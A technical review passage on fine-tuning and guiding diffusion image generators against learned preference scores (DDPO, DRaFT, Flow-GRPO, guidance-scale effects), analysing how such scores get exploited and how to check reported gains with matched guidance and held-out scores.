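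The starting noise can also be searched for a higher score, with the prompt and weights fixed. Trying N random seeds is best-of-N selection. DOODL, a baseline in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), uses gradient steps instead of random tries. It generates an image, scores it, works back through the sampling steps to find how each value in the starting noise affected the score, adjusts the noise and repeats. The weights don't change, so the search has to start again for every prompt. The N-fold limit on best-of-N selection doesn't apply here either. The generator was trained to start from ordinary Gaussian noise, and enough adjustment could take the noise outside the range covered in training.

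### Policy gradients

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats the making of a picture as a series of decisions. At each step the generator takes the prompt $c$ and the noisy image $x_t$, predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the next image, and adds some random noise to get $x_{t-1}$. A round of training then goes as follows:

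1. Generate pictures and record every intermediate image.
2. Score the finished pictures.
3. For every step of every picture, find the change in the weights that would make that step more likely, and multiply the change by the picture's score.
4. Average these changes over the pictures and update the weights.

In symbols, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

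Each step is Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, so the gradient of its log-probability is proportional to $(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$. The update therefore moves the mean towards where the random noise took the high-scoring pictures. It uses only the score's value for each picture, so any score that a program can compute will work. To use a batch more than once, Black and colleagues weight each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clip that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the generator.

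Stable Diffusion 1.4 switched from naturalistic images to artistic drawings when it was trained with the LAION predictor as the reward and 45 common animals as prompts. When the reward was for small JPEG files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When it was for large files, the model produced high-frequency noise and sharp edges.

The drawings may or may not count as exploitation. The highest-rated images in the LAION predictor's training data were mostly artworks, so the result may reflect its raters' taste. A similar question arises with another reward, for which the vision-language model LLaVA described each image and the description was compared with the prompt. The images became much more faithful to prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like or artistic. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing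 human activities are usually cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would make the change exploitation. They chose not to study overoptimisation, so their pictures don't show how far the drift would eventually go.

DPOK, which appeared at about the same time as DDPO, uses a policy gradient with ImageReward as the reward and adds a KL penalty. It mostly trains a separate model for each prompt, whereas DDPO trains on many prompts at once.

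Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO extend the approach to flow models. The usual flow sampler is deterministic, which leaves no random steps to make more or less likely, so these methods use a version that adds noise as it goes. They generate a group of images for each prompt and turn each score $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The update makes the steps that produced above-average images more likely and the steps that produced below-average images less likely. Clipping limits how much the generator can change in one round, but not how much it can change over the whole run.

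He et al. give an example in which the reward was the accuracy of the text in the picture. When asked for a storefront with a word written on it, a model trained with Flow-GRPO produced unrealistic, noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds and visual artefacts. Flow-GRPO was the baseline they set out to beat, so they may have picked an unusually bad example, but a score that measures only the lettering does not reward preserving anything else.

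### What GRPO does to small differences

As the previous section showed, the votes behind a preference score leave an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Subtracting the group's mean cancels that offset. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it can amplify noise. Take four images with HPSv2 scores of 0.2800, 0.2801, 0.2802 and 0.2803. Their mean is 0.28015 and their standard deviation is about 0.00011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four images with scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 get the same advantages. Gaps of 0.0001 are almost certainly noise, but the generator receives as strong a signal from them as from gaps 500 times as large.

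This matters more as training goes on. If the error in the score and the true quality within a group both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between advantage and quality is 0.71. If the images become so alike that the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.1 while the error stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.10. The advantages remain just as large, so the weights keep changing at much the same rate, but now mostly in response to error.

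### How far a KL penalty lets the generator move

The first section described the best distribution under a KL penalty, and a short argument shows where it comes from. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one image to another can't improve the objective, so $\tilde R(x)-\beta\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$ must be the same for every image. Rearranging gives

$$p^*(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}$$

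where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". In the earlier example of two equally likely images whose scores differ by 0.1, the optimum favoured the higher-scoring one by 7.4 to 1 at $\beta=0.05$. The ratio rises to 12 to 1 at $\beta=0.04$ and to about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$.

The formula also shows how much higher a bizarre image must score to become as common as an ordinary one. If the reference model produces it a millionth as often, it needs a lead of $\beta\ln 10^6\approx13.8\beta$, which is 0.55 at $\beta=0.04$ but only 0.14 at $\beta=0.01$. A weak penalty therefore protects only against exploits with a small score advantage.

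Whether a given $\beta$ is weak depends on the units of the score, so a value copied from another paper means little without that paper's scale. On HPSv2's raw scale, a lead of 0.005 at $\beta=0.01$ makes an image 1.6 times as likely. Some papers multiply the same score by 100, so the lead becomes 0.5 and the ratio at the same $\beta$ becomes about $5\times10^{21}$.

GRPO's normalisation also changes the effective strength of the penalty. If the standard deviation $s$ stays fixed, dividing the scores by $s$ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. For the four nearly identical scores above, $\beta=0.04$ then acts like a $\beta$ of about 0.0000045 on the raw scale. In practice $s$ changes as the generator does, but in raw score units the penalty is still weakest for the prompts where the images' scores differ least.

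### Backpropagating through the score

Preference scores are neural networks, so a program can compute how the score would change with each pixel of the finished image $x_0$. The sampling steps are also differentiable, and the chain rule joins the two:

$$\nabla_\theta r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

This calculation gives the direction in which to change the weights, so training does not have to rely on random noise happening to produce a better picture. The methods differ mainly in how many sampling steps the gradient passes through.

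DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), from Clark and colleagues, runs all 50 sampling steps, scores the image and passes the gradient back through every step. To save memory, it trains only small added matrices (LoRA weights) and recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them. The gradient tends to explode over so many steps, so a variant called DRaFT-K passes it back through only the last K. When Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION score, results got worse once K exceeded 10, and K = 1 made the best use of computing time. Training through only the last steps still affects the whole image, because every step uses the same weights. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image, repeats the last denoising step and adds the resulting gradients to the original ones. Doing this twice per image made training about twice as efficient, with around 10% more computation.

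ReFL came earlier. It stops at a random step near the end of sampling, jumps straight to a prediction of the clean image,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}$$

and scores that prediction. Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the known proportions of image and noise at step $t$. The gradient passes only through the jump. If the jump always happens at the last step, ReFL is the same as DRaFT with K = 1.

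According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), AlignProp relies on the same idea as DRaFT. The survey gives the example of training a generator to draw exactly two of an object. It also describes LaSRO, which trains a differentiable substitute for scores that have no usable gradient. The generator then optimises an estimate of a score that is itself an estimate of human votes.

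When Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION score, the images improved at first, but the methods eventually produced only very similar, high-scoring pictures. Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic. After a longer training run on PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score together, the model sometimes filled pictures with detail even when the prompt called for a simple style.

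*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* describes later stages of collapse. It used DRaFT with K = 2 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and found a different fault for each score:

- CLIP: pixelated textures and lost detail, so that the picture looks blurred.
- HPS: heavy over-saturation, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes.
- HP, the prompt-blind score from the previous section: artefacts along edges and over-saturated colour transitions.
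- ICT, the score built to tolerate extra detail: overly smooth transitions and a loss of depth, the mildest of the four.

For a given score, the faults looked much the same across several training set-ups. This suggests that the faults depend heavily on the score. But all the set-ups used backpropagation, so it's unclear whether reinforcement learning would have produced the same ones.

### Does gradient access make exploitation worse?

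Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, usually come from following the classifier's gradient. Clark and colleagues deliberately did something similar when they fine-tuned a generator so that a standard image classifier would label one animal as another, such as a mouse as a cat. The generated animals mostly kept their shape but acquired cat-like textures. Backpropagation can therefore train a generator to fool a network, and it is also fast. DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images.

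But that speed makes the comparison hard to interpret. Without a KL penalty, DDPO and DRaFT both maximise the average score, and both do best by producing only the top-scoring image for each prompt. A much faster method will start producing images that exploit the score sooner, even if the slower one would eventually produce the same kind of images. To find out whether gradients make the images worse, you would have to stop both methods at the same score and ask people to compare the results. Clark and colleagues instead compared the scores reached after a given number of scored images. The storefront pictures from He and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning can ruin images without any gradient from the score.

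Some theory supports the suspicion for reward guidance, a related technique that uses the score's gradient to steer sampling and keeps the weights fixed. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyses the case where the generator's output is Gaussian and the reward is minus the squared distance from a target point. Reward guidance aims to sample from the KL optimum above, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. Exact guidance requires averaging over all the pictures that the current noisy image might become, so practical methods estimate that average from a few samples, or only one.

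In a direction where the generator's variance is $v$, let $u=\lambda v$. Exact guidance moves the mean a fraction $2u/(1+2u)$ of the way to the target and divides the variance by $1+2u$. With one sample, the fraction becomes $\sqrt{\pi u}\,e^{-u}\,\text{erfi}(\sqrt u)$, where erfi is the imaginary error function, and the variance is multiplied by $e^{-2u}$. At $u=1$, exact guidance moves the mean 67% of the way and keeps 33% of the variance. The one-sample version moves it 108% of the way, past the point with the highest reward, and keeps 14% of the variance. Using more samples helps very slowly, because the result with $k$ samples can differ from the one-sample result by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$.

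The reward in this example has no errors, so the overshoot comes entirely from the approximate guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that the insight also applies when guiding the generator FLUX.1 with ImageReward. It does not necessarily apply to DRaFT, which changes the model's weights and does not aim for the KL optimum.

They also give an example where gradients don't help. Half of the generator's pictures are good and half are bad, and the reward jumps between two values. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so guidance gives a good picture only 50% of the time, however large the jump. Picking the best of $n$ pictures gives a good one with probability $1-2^{-n}$, or 97% with five pictures.

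The evidence supports the claims that access to a score's gradients makes the score faster to exploit and that approximate guidance can overshoot. It doesn't show that images from gradient-trained models are worse than other images with the same score.

### Do prompts with different maximum scores cause exploitation?

The explanations so far blame errors in the score or in the way a method follows it. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* argues that there is a further cause, which is using the same target for every prompt. It writes the usual loss as

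$$L(x)=C-\sum_k w_kR^k(x)$$

where $R^k$ are the scores, $w_k$ their weights, and $C$ a constant meant as an upper bound on the total. For each prompt, some set of images is acceptable to people, and the highest total in that set varies between prompts. Suppose the maximum is 0.30 for one prompt and 0.26 for another, and $C$ is 0.30. Training pushes the second prompt's images towards 0.30, and they can get past 0.26 only by becoming unacceptable. In support, the paper shows that ICT scores covered different ranges for 20 prompts, with 50 images each.

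Maximum scores probably do differ between prompts, if only because the votes don't determine each prompt's offset. But the constant in this loss can't cause the trouble, because its derivative is zero and training makes exactly the same updates whether $C$ is 0.30 or 1,000. Images go past 0.26 because the loss always rewards a higher score, and they would do so even if every prompt had the same maximum. A shared target would matter in a loss that is lowest at the target, such as $(C-R)^2$, because images for low-maximum prompts would overshoot their maximum while those for high-maximum prompts would stop short of theirs.

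The proof also has a gap when there is more than one score. The total can exceed the acceptable maximum even if no score exceeds its own maximum, which contradicts the proof's conclusion. Suppose the only two acceptable images score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both scores have a weight of 1. Each image has a total of 1. An image that scores (0.9, 0.9) has a total of 1.8, but neither of its scores is above 1. The argument also assumes, without proof, that such an image must look bad.

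Flow-GRPO is a counterexample to the idea that the root cause is a difference in maximum score between prompts. The images made by He and colleagues got worse even though Flow-GRPO compares each image only with others for the same prompt, and the accuracy of text in a picture has the same maximum for every prompt.

Two of the paper's baselines provide a fairly direct test, because they replace the shared target with an estimated maximum for each prompt and change little else. One uses a weighted sum of the estimated maxima, and the other minimises the squared distance between each score and its estimated maximum. The table shows how often the tuned model's image beat the original model's on all four scores (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP), and how often it lost on all four.

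| Training target | Better on all four (%) | Worse on all four (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, four choices of weights | 12.4 to 13.4 | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| Per prompt, weighted sum | 13.7 | 3.5 |
| Per prompt, separate squared errors | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Full method | 17.1 | 2.4 |

Per-prompt targets alone made almost no difference in one version and made results worse in the other. The full method did better, but it also matches images to targets by optimal transport, drops a score when a vision-language model detects collapse, and later switches to targets that change during training. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether maximum scores differ between prompts.

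The human comparisons give the idea slightly more support. Annotators preferred the full method to a shared-target model 79.6% of the time, but preferred it to the two per-prompt versions only 73.1% and 68.8% of the time. This suggests that the per-prompt models made somewhat better images than the shared-target model. However, every win rate in that comparison matches a whole number of wins out of 93, so there were probably only about 93 judgements per opponent. With so few judgements, the gap between 79.6% and 73.1% is about one standard error, and the gap between 79.6% and 68.8% is less than two.

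Another result in the paper doesn't fit its argument well. For a single prompt, the paper tracked the average scores of 50 images at each of several points in training, and human experts judged that HPS had caused exploitation from step 200. By the paper's account, HPS should have risen past its acceptable maximum, but it fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.245 at step 300 and 0.224 at step 500, while ICT rose from 0.78 to 0.87. The experts may have blamed the wrong score, or training on other prompts may have changed the shared weights in a way that made the images for this prompt worse.

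## Checking whether stronger prompt guidance explains a gain

Raising the guidance scale is probably the easiest way to raise a preference score, because it means changing one setting, with no training, search or access to the score. To check a reported gain, researchers can therefore raise the old model's guidance scale and see whether it matches the new result. If it does, the scores are no reason to prefer the new method to the old model with stronger guidance. Xie, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance Matters*, ran this check on eight sampling methods, which change how a fixed model generates an image. Stronger guidance accounted for much of the apparent advantage that several of the methods had over plain classifier-free guidance (CFG).

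### How the scores respond to the guidance scale

The simplest demonstration in the paper uses Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse." As the guidance scale increases from 5.5 to 10, 15 and 20, the HPSv2 score rises from 31.45 to 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60, and the picture becomes oversaturated. By the rough conversion given earlier for HPSv2, the total rise corresponds to a prediction that about 76% of people would choose the picture at 20 over the one at 5.5.

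There is a theoretical reason to expect damage at high guidance scales. *What does guidance do?* (2024) gives a simple example in which the model makes small errors in its predictions for rare images. However small these errors are, a large enough scale takes the output outside the range of the real data.

One prompt proves little, but the paper also lists average scores for plain CFG at several scales, on 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts:

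| Guidance scale | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 (standard) | 28.51 | 0.845 | 22.50 | 6.11 | 6.84 |
| 5.98 | 28.68 | 0.884 | 22.56 | 6.13 | 7.34 |
| 6.10 | 28.70 | 0.893 | 22.56 | 6.12 | 7.36 |
| 7.47 | 28.90 | 0.955 | 22.63 | 6.12 | 7.66 |
| 8.14 | 28.70 | 0.931 | 22.55 | 6.02 | 7.23 |
| 8.27 | 28.96 | 0.955 | 22.61 | 6.10 | 7.46 |
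| 8.91 | 29.05 | 0.990 | 22.64 | 6.10 | 7.61 |
| 13.51 | 28.80 | 0.909 | 22.40 | 6.00 | 7.20 |
| 15.05 | 29.30 | 1.032 | 22.61 | 5.99 | 7.62 |

HPSv2, ImageReward and HPSv3 are all higher at every raised guidance scale than at 5.5, so the newer HPSv3 has the same problem. The shape of the curves is less reliable, because the runs at 8.14 and 8.27 differ by 0.26 points of HPSv2, which such a small change in scale can hardly explain, and HPSv3 jumps by half a point between 5.5 and 5.98. Some of the runs probably used different samplers, since three of the eight methods don't use the paper's default sampler.

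The paper contradicts itself about PickScore. The caption to its plot of scores against scale lists PickScore and the aesthetic predictor as exceptions to the upward trend, but the discussion includes PickScore among the scores that large scales strongly affect. The averages may reconcile the two statements, since PickScore rises until the scale reaches about 9 and is no higher at larger scales. A modest increase in guidance can therefore inflate PickScore even though an extreme one doesn't. *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in PickScore when it varied the strength of a different kind of guidance.

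Stronger guidance affects the aesthetic predictor's score the least. The score barely changes up to a guidance scale of 9 and then drops slightly, which is why Xie and colleagues call the predictor a fair judge. That is too generous, because the predictor ignores the prompt and can be exploited in other ways, as the previous section showed.

### Is it the colour?

Stronger guidance changes a picture's content as well as its colour, so a higher score could come from either change. To isolate colour, Xie and colleagues took 20 photographs from COCO, edited only their saturation, and tested for each photograph whether the score rose with saturation. HPSv2 and ImageReward each had a significant positive rank correlation with saturation for 14 of the 20 photographs. They then generated pictures for 20 prompts at different guidance scales. Saturation and score had a significant positive correlation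 for 15 prompts with HPSv2 and 12 with ImageReward.

The photographs are the better evidence because only their colour changed. But a rank correlation shows only that the score tends to rise with saturation. It can be perfect even when the differences are tiny, so the test doesn't establish how much of the guidance effect comes from saturation. The paper also acknowledges that people like colourful pictures, so a score that rises with saturation is wrong only if it keeps rising after people start to object to the extra colour.

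Stronger guidance does not always raise ImageReward. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) measured ImageReward under plain CFG at scales of 3, 5, 7 and 9 and got 0.65, 0.71, 0.43 and −0.03, while saturation rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.56. A variant of guidance that held saturation at about 0.23 reached an ImageReward of 0.83 at the highest scale. ImageReward was therefore sensitive to the damage from strong guidance in that experiment. The bias towards strong guidance depends on the generator and on the range of scales.

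### Finding the matching scale

Many sampling methods don't have a guidance scale that can be compared directly with CFG's, because they steer away from a deliberately weakened prediction or alter the sampling steps. Xie and colleagues therefore compute an effective guidance scale, which measures how much ordinary guidance a method applies in practice.

At each step, let $\Delta=\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x,\varnothing)$, the difference that plain CFG multiplies by $s$. Another method ends up at some other noise estimate $\epsilon^*$, which can be split into a part along $\Delta$ and a part at right angles to it:

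$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon(x,\varnothing)+s_t\,\Delta+\epsilon^{\perp},\qquad \langle\epsilon^{\perp},\Delta\rangle=0$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $\Delta$ removes the perpendicular part and leaves

$$s_t=\frac{\langle\epsilon^*-\epsilon(x,\varnothing),\,\Delta\rangle}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

Suppose the noise had only two components, with $\Delta=(2,0)$, and a method moved $(16,6)$ from the unprompted prediction. Then $s_t=32/4=8$, and the perpendicular part is $(0,6)$. Plain CFG comes closest to this update at a scale of 8, but it can't reproduce the remaining $(0,6)$. The paper averages $s_t$ over all sampling steps to get a single effective scale.

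Some methods alter the noisy image directly and never state a noise estimate. For these, one can run the sampler's formula backwards. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, and with $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ again the proportions of image and noise at step $t$, the estimate that would have produced the observed step is

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{\alpha_t x_{t-1}-\alpha_{t-1}x_t}{\alpha_t\sigma_{t-1}-\alpha_{t-1}\sigma_t}$$

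Averaging discards the timing of the guidance, which can affect image quality. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a constant scale of 4.14 and with a schedule that applies guidance only at some noise levels and averages 4.02. The constant scale got an FID of 20.15 and the schedule 15.80. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. A method can therefore differ from its matched baseline simply because it concentrates its guidance in different steps. Replaying the whole sequence of $s_t$ values would give a closer match, but still an approximate one, since the two samplers soon reach different noisy images.

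### Comparing methods at equal guidance

The comparison then needs three pictures for each prompt: one from the new method, one from plain CFG at its standard scale, and one from plain CFG at the method's effective scale. Xie and colleagues calculate the method's win rate against each baseline. The table gives their results for SDXL on the 3,200 HPD prompts, where the standard scale is 5.5. The last column averages the win rates on HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor.

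| Method | What it changes | Effective scale | HPSv2 win rate, standard baseline (%) | HPSv2 win rate, matched baseline (%) | Average win rate, matched baseline (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Sampling | Alternates denoising with steps back towards noise under weaker guidance | 12.4 | 91 | 72 | 62 |
| CFG++ | Reformulates guidance to keep samples close to realistic images | 9.1 | 83 | 66 | 53 |
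| SAG | Steers away from a prediction made with altered attention | 7.4 | 80 | 64 | 53 |
| SEG | As SAG, with a different alteration | 6.1 | 70 | 66 | 49 |
| PAG | As SAG, with a different alteration | 6.0 | 68 | 65 | 51 |
| TDG | Steers away from a prediction made with half the prompt | 8.3 | 67 | 47 | 48 |
| FreeU | Amplifies some of the network's internal features | 7.4 | 63 | 50 | 42 |
| APG | Removes part of the guidance to reduce saturation | 13.3 | 18 | 19 | 41 |

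TDG is the paper's own invention, which the main text presents as a method that raises scores without improving pictures. It replaces a random half of the prompt's tokens with empty ones and steers away from the resulting prediction as well as the unprompted one. Two settings, $g=1.8$ and $\beta=2.6$, control its strength. Its formula multiplies the ordinary guidance direction by

$$\frac{s\,g\,\beta}{\beta+1}=\frac{5.5\times1.8\times2.6}{3.6}=7.15$$

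before the new term adds anything, so it is stronger than the 5.5 baseline by construction. Xie and colleagues also chose $g$ and $\beta$ by grid search for the highest HPSv2 win rate over standard CFG, without giving the baseline the same tuning. The resulting 67% looks like a respectable improvement. Against CFG at 8.3 it turns into 47%, a slight loss.

This is good evidence that a 67% win rate can come from stronger guidance alone, but it doesn't quite prove that TDG is worthless. The paper's appendix argues that TDG is a real improvement because it searches a wider space of updates, and nobody asked people to compare TDG's pictures with plain CFG's.

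The size of the drop does not reliably show whether a method works. Z-Sampling and TDG both lose about 20 points when the guidance is matched, but Z-Sampling still wins 72% of the time on HPSv2, 60% on ImageReward, 65% on PickScore and 67% on the aesthetic predictor. It loses only on CLIPScore (45%). So stronger guidance explains part of Z-Sampling's gain and nearly all of TDG's. PAG loses only 4 points and APG loses none, which does not fit the abstract's claim that every method suffers severely.

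PAG's weakness is instead that its gain on HPSv2 doesn't carry over to most of the other scores. Stronger guidance can't explain its 65% on HPSv2, because its effective guidance scale is barely above the standard one. But at matched guidance it gets 49% on ImageReward, 43% on PickScore and 40% on CLIPScore.

With 3,200 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is under one percentage point. With the 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, it is about five points, so TDG's 48% win rate there is indistinguishable from a tie.

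### What matching cannot correct

The matched comparison still relies on the biased scores. When two pictures have the same effective guidance scale, a bias towards strong guidance largely cancels out, but a bias towards saturation may not, because methods can differ in saturation at the same scale.

APG is the clearest case. It runs at a nominal scale of 15 but removes the part of the update that causes oversaturation, so the matched baseline, at a scale of 13.3, produces much more saturated pictures. Under HPSv2, APG's win rate is 19% against that baseline and 18% against standard CFG. Under the aesthetic predictor, it is 51% in both comparisons. Xie and colleagues conclude that APG's restrained colour lowers its scores on metrics other than the aesthetic predictor.

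That is plausible, but their figures for APG seem inconsistent. On Pick-a-Pic, APG wins only 20% of prompts by HPSv2 yet has a higher average than standard CFG, 28.70 against 28.51. If APG typically lost by 0.3 points, it would have to win by about 2.2 points on average, nearly twice the entire rise in the astronaut example's score from scale 5.5 to 20. The averages and win rates seem more likely to come from different runs. The averages for the HPD prompts also match those for Pick-a-Pic in every row, presumably because of a copying error.

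A separate test suggests that HPSv2 may undervalue APG. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin, 2026) compared eight guidance methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 [klein], using automated tests of prompt-following. APG scored highest in five of the ten combinations of model and test, but only one of those leads over plain CFG exceeded the margin of error. APG doesn't appear to sacrifice prompt-following for calmer colour, at least on those models. No method beat plain CFG consistently, which supports the general scepticism in *Guidance Matters* with evidence that doesn't rely on preference scores.

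Sergievskii and colleagues also report that the original papers on CFG++, SAG, PAG, SEG and APG mostly relied on FID, Inception Score (a classifier-based measure of quality and variety) or CLIPScore. This qualifies the accusation that the methods overfit preference models. Later comparisons may have used preference scores to make these methods look better, but their developers don't seem to have based their original case on those scores.

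### Is stronger guidance itself an improvement?

A gain that comes from stronger guidance can still be real, since the score may reflect a closer match to the prompt. On the prompt-following benchmark GenEval, Xie and colleagues report 55.8% for SDXL at a guidance scale of 5.5. All eight matched baselines scored higher, from 56.1% to 59.6%. Counting improved most, from 38% to as much as 49%. Most of these figures appear to rest on one image per prompt, so each overall score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but eight results in the same direction are reasonably convincing. TDG scored 58.3% against 57.2% for its matched baseline, a difference well within the noise.

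Prompt-following seems to stop improving at a lower guidance scale than HPSv2 does. On another benchmark, OneIG, SDXL's score for alignment with the prompt rose from 0.564 at a scale of 5.5 to 0.594 at 8 and was the same at 10. Diversity fell from 0.440 to 0.404 between 5.5 and 10. HPSv2 for the astronaut was still rising at 15. These results come from different prompts, but they suggest that better prompt-following explains more of the rise in HPSv2 at moderate scales than at extreme ones.

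The value of stronger guidance also depends on how many pictures the user generates. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compared guidance scales of 1, 3.5 and 7. Strong guidance usually helped when users could generate only a few pictures per prompt, but its advantage narrowed and often reversed with more pictures. It made success more reliable on prompts the model could already handle, but in several tests it left more prompts with no successful picture. Someone who plans to pick the best of many pictures may therefore do better with weaker guidance, even if stronger guidance gets higher single-picture scores.

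Human votes support moderate guidance. Backour and colleagues collected 1,458 votes from 41 people in an informal blind study of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their ratings imply that people would choose a picture made at a guidance scale of 4.14 over one made at 1.6 about 73% of the time, and over one made at 2.4 about 59% of the time. FID was best at 1.6, so judging by FID alone would have led to too little guidance. HPSv2 scores pictures made at 20 higher than those made at 5.5, but the study tested no constant scale above 4.14. It therefore cannot show whether people would also prefer the pictures made at 20, or at what scale between 5.5 and 20 they would start to prefer less guidance.

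*Guidance Matters* has no human ratings either, so its central claim, that scores keep rising after pictures have got worse, rests on readers' judgment of its example images. In the missing experiment, people would compare pictures from a new method with pictures from plain CFG at the matched scale. *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* (2024) had already reported a similar user study for guidance that varies during sampling, comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures made at settings that gave similar CLIPScores. Matching on a score avoids having to calculate an effective scale, but it controls only for what that score measures.

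*Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its method, S²-Guidance, won 31.0% of the overall votes against four other methods, including plain CFG. That share doesn't show how CFG would have done at a higher scale. When *Images Talk Back* (2026) added S²-Guidance to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a CFG scale of 7.5, the best GenEval result was 0.681, slightly below the 0.689 of plain CFG at the same scale.

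### Running the check on another model

A sweep over several guidance scales is safer than a single matched run, because generators differ in how much stronger guidance can raise their scores. On Flux-dev, *CFG-Ctrl* (2026) found that plain CFG did best at the default scale of 2 and got worse quickly above it. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Xie and colleagues found that raising the scale from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 9.6 added at most 0.13 points of HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with up to 0.79 for SDXL. On models like Flux-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, failing to match the new result by raising guidance rules out few explanations for the gain, since guidance could not have raised the score much anyway.

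The sampler, number of steps, prompts and random seeds should stay the same across the sweep. The Stable Diffusion 2.1 results in *Guidance Matters* show why. Two plain CFG baselines at scales of 11.2 and 11.8 averaged 26.00 and 26.66 on HPSv2. That 0.66-point gap is larger than the gap between either of them and the standard baseline at 5.5, which averaged 26.25. If the new method's settings were tuned on a score, the old model's guidance scale should be tuned the same way on the same prompts.

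The simplest check for a fine-tuned model is to sweep the guidance scale of both the original and the tuned model and compare the two curves. In principle, one could also calculate the effective scale here too, using the original model's two predictions to define $\Delta$ and the tuned model's guided prediction as $\epsilon^*$. *Guidance Matters* tested only sampling methods, so it is an open question whether this calculation works when the weights have changed. Fine-tuning can also alter a picture in ways that no guidance scale reproduces, and a tuned model that scores higher than the original does at any scale in the sweep may have exploited the score in some other way.

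## Setting up a test on scores that were not optimised

If stronger guidance can't account for a gain, the next check is whether the gain also appears on held-out scores. The test has six steps:

1. Write down the optimised score, including its version. If training used a weighted sum, every score in the sum counts as optimised.
2. Choose the held-out scores before looking at any results. With five unrelated scores and no real change, at least one will rise about 97% of the time, so anyone who chooses afterwards will nearly always find support.
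3. Fix the prompts, random seeds, sampler, number of sampling steps and guidance scale, and use them for every model, including the original one.
4. Save checkpoints (copies of the model) throughout training, and compare models that have reached the same optimised score rather than models that have trained for the same number of steps.
5. Plot each held-out score against the optimised score for all the checkpoints, which shows where the two part.
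6. Repeat the comparison on prompts that played no part in training.

### Choosing scores that make different mistakes

In the earlier best-of-100 example, where quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1, selection raised the score by 3.55 and quality by 1.77.

Now judge the winning images with a held-out score that is also quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the two scores' errors are independent, selecting on one has no effect on the other's errors. The held-out score then rises by 1.77 on average, which is the true gain. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, part of the optimised score's error carries over:

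$$\text{held-out gain}=1.77+1.77\rho$$

At $\rho=0.5$ the held-out score rises by 2.66 and overstates the real gain by half. At $\rho=1$ it rises by 3.55 and reveals nothing.

The error correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real value is hard to measure. In this example, two scores correlate at 0.5 across ordinary images if their errors are independent, and at 0.75 if their errors correlate at 0.5. But independent errors would also give 0.75 if the variance of quality were 3 instead of 1. Telling these cases apart requires human votes on the same images, in addition to the scores.

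A rough way to check whether two scores share errors is to count how often both disagree with the voters on the same pair. On HPDv3's test pairs, PickScore is wrong 34.4% of the time and HPSv3 23.1%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 7.9% of pairs. A much higher figure would suggest shared errors, although some excess is likely anyway because both scores will tend to be wrong on pairs where people disagree. The result would also apply only to ordinary images, because two scores built on CLIP might make unrelated mistakes on those and still overrate the same strange textures after optimisation.

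The safest choice is therefore a score with a different backbone and different voters, such as HPSv3 for a model trained on PickScore.

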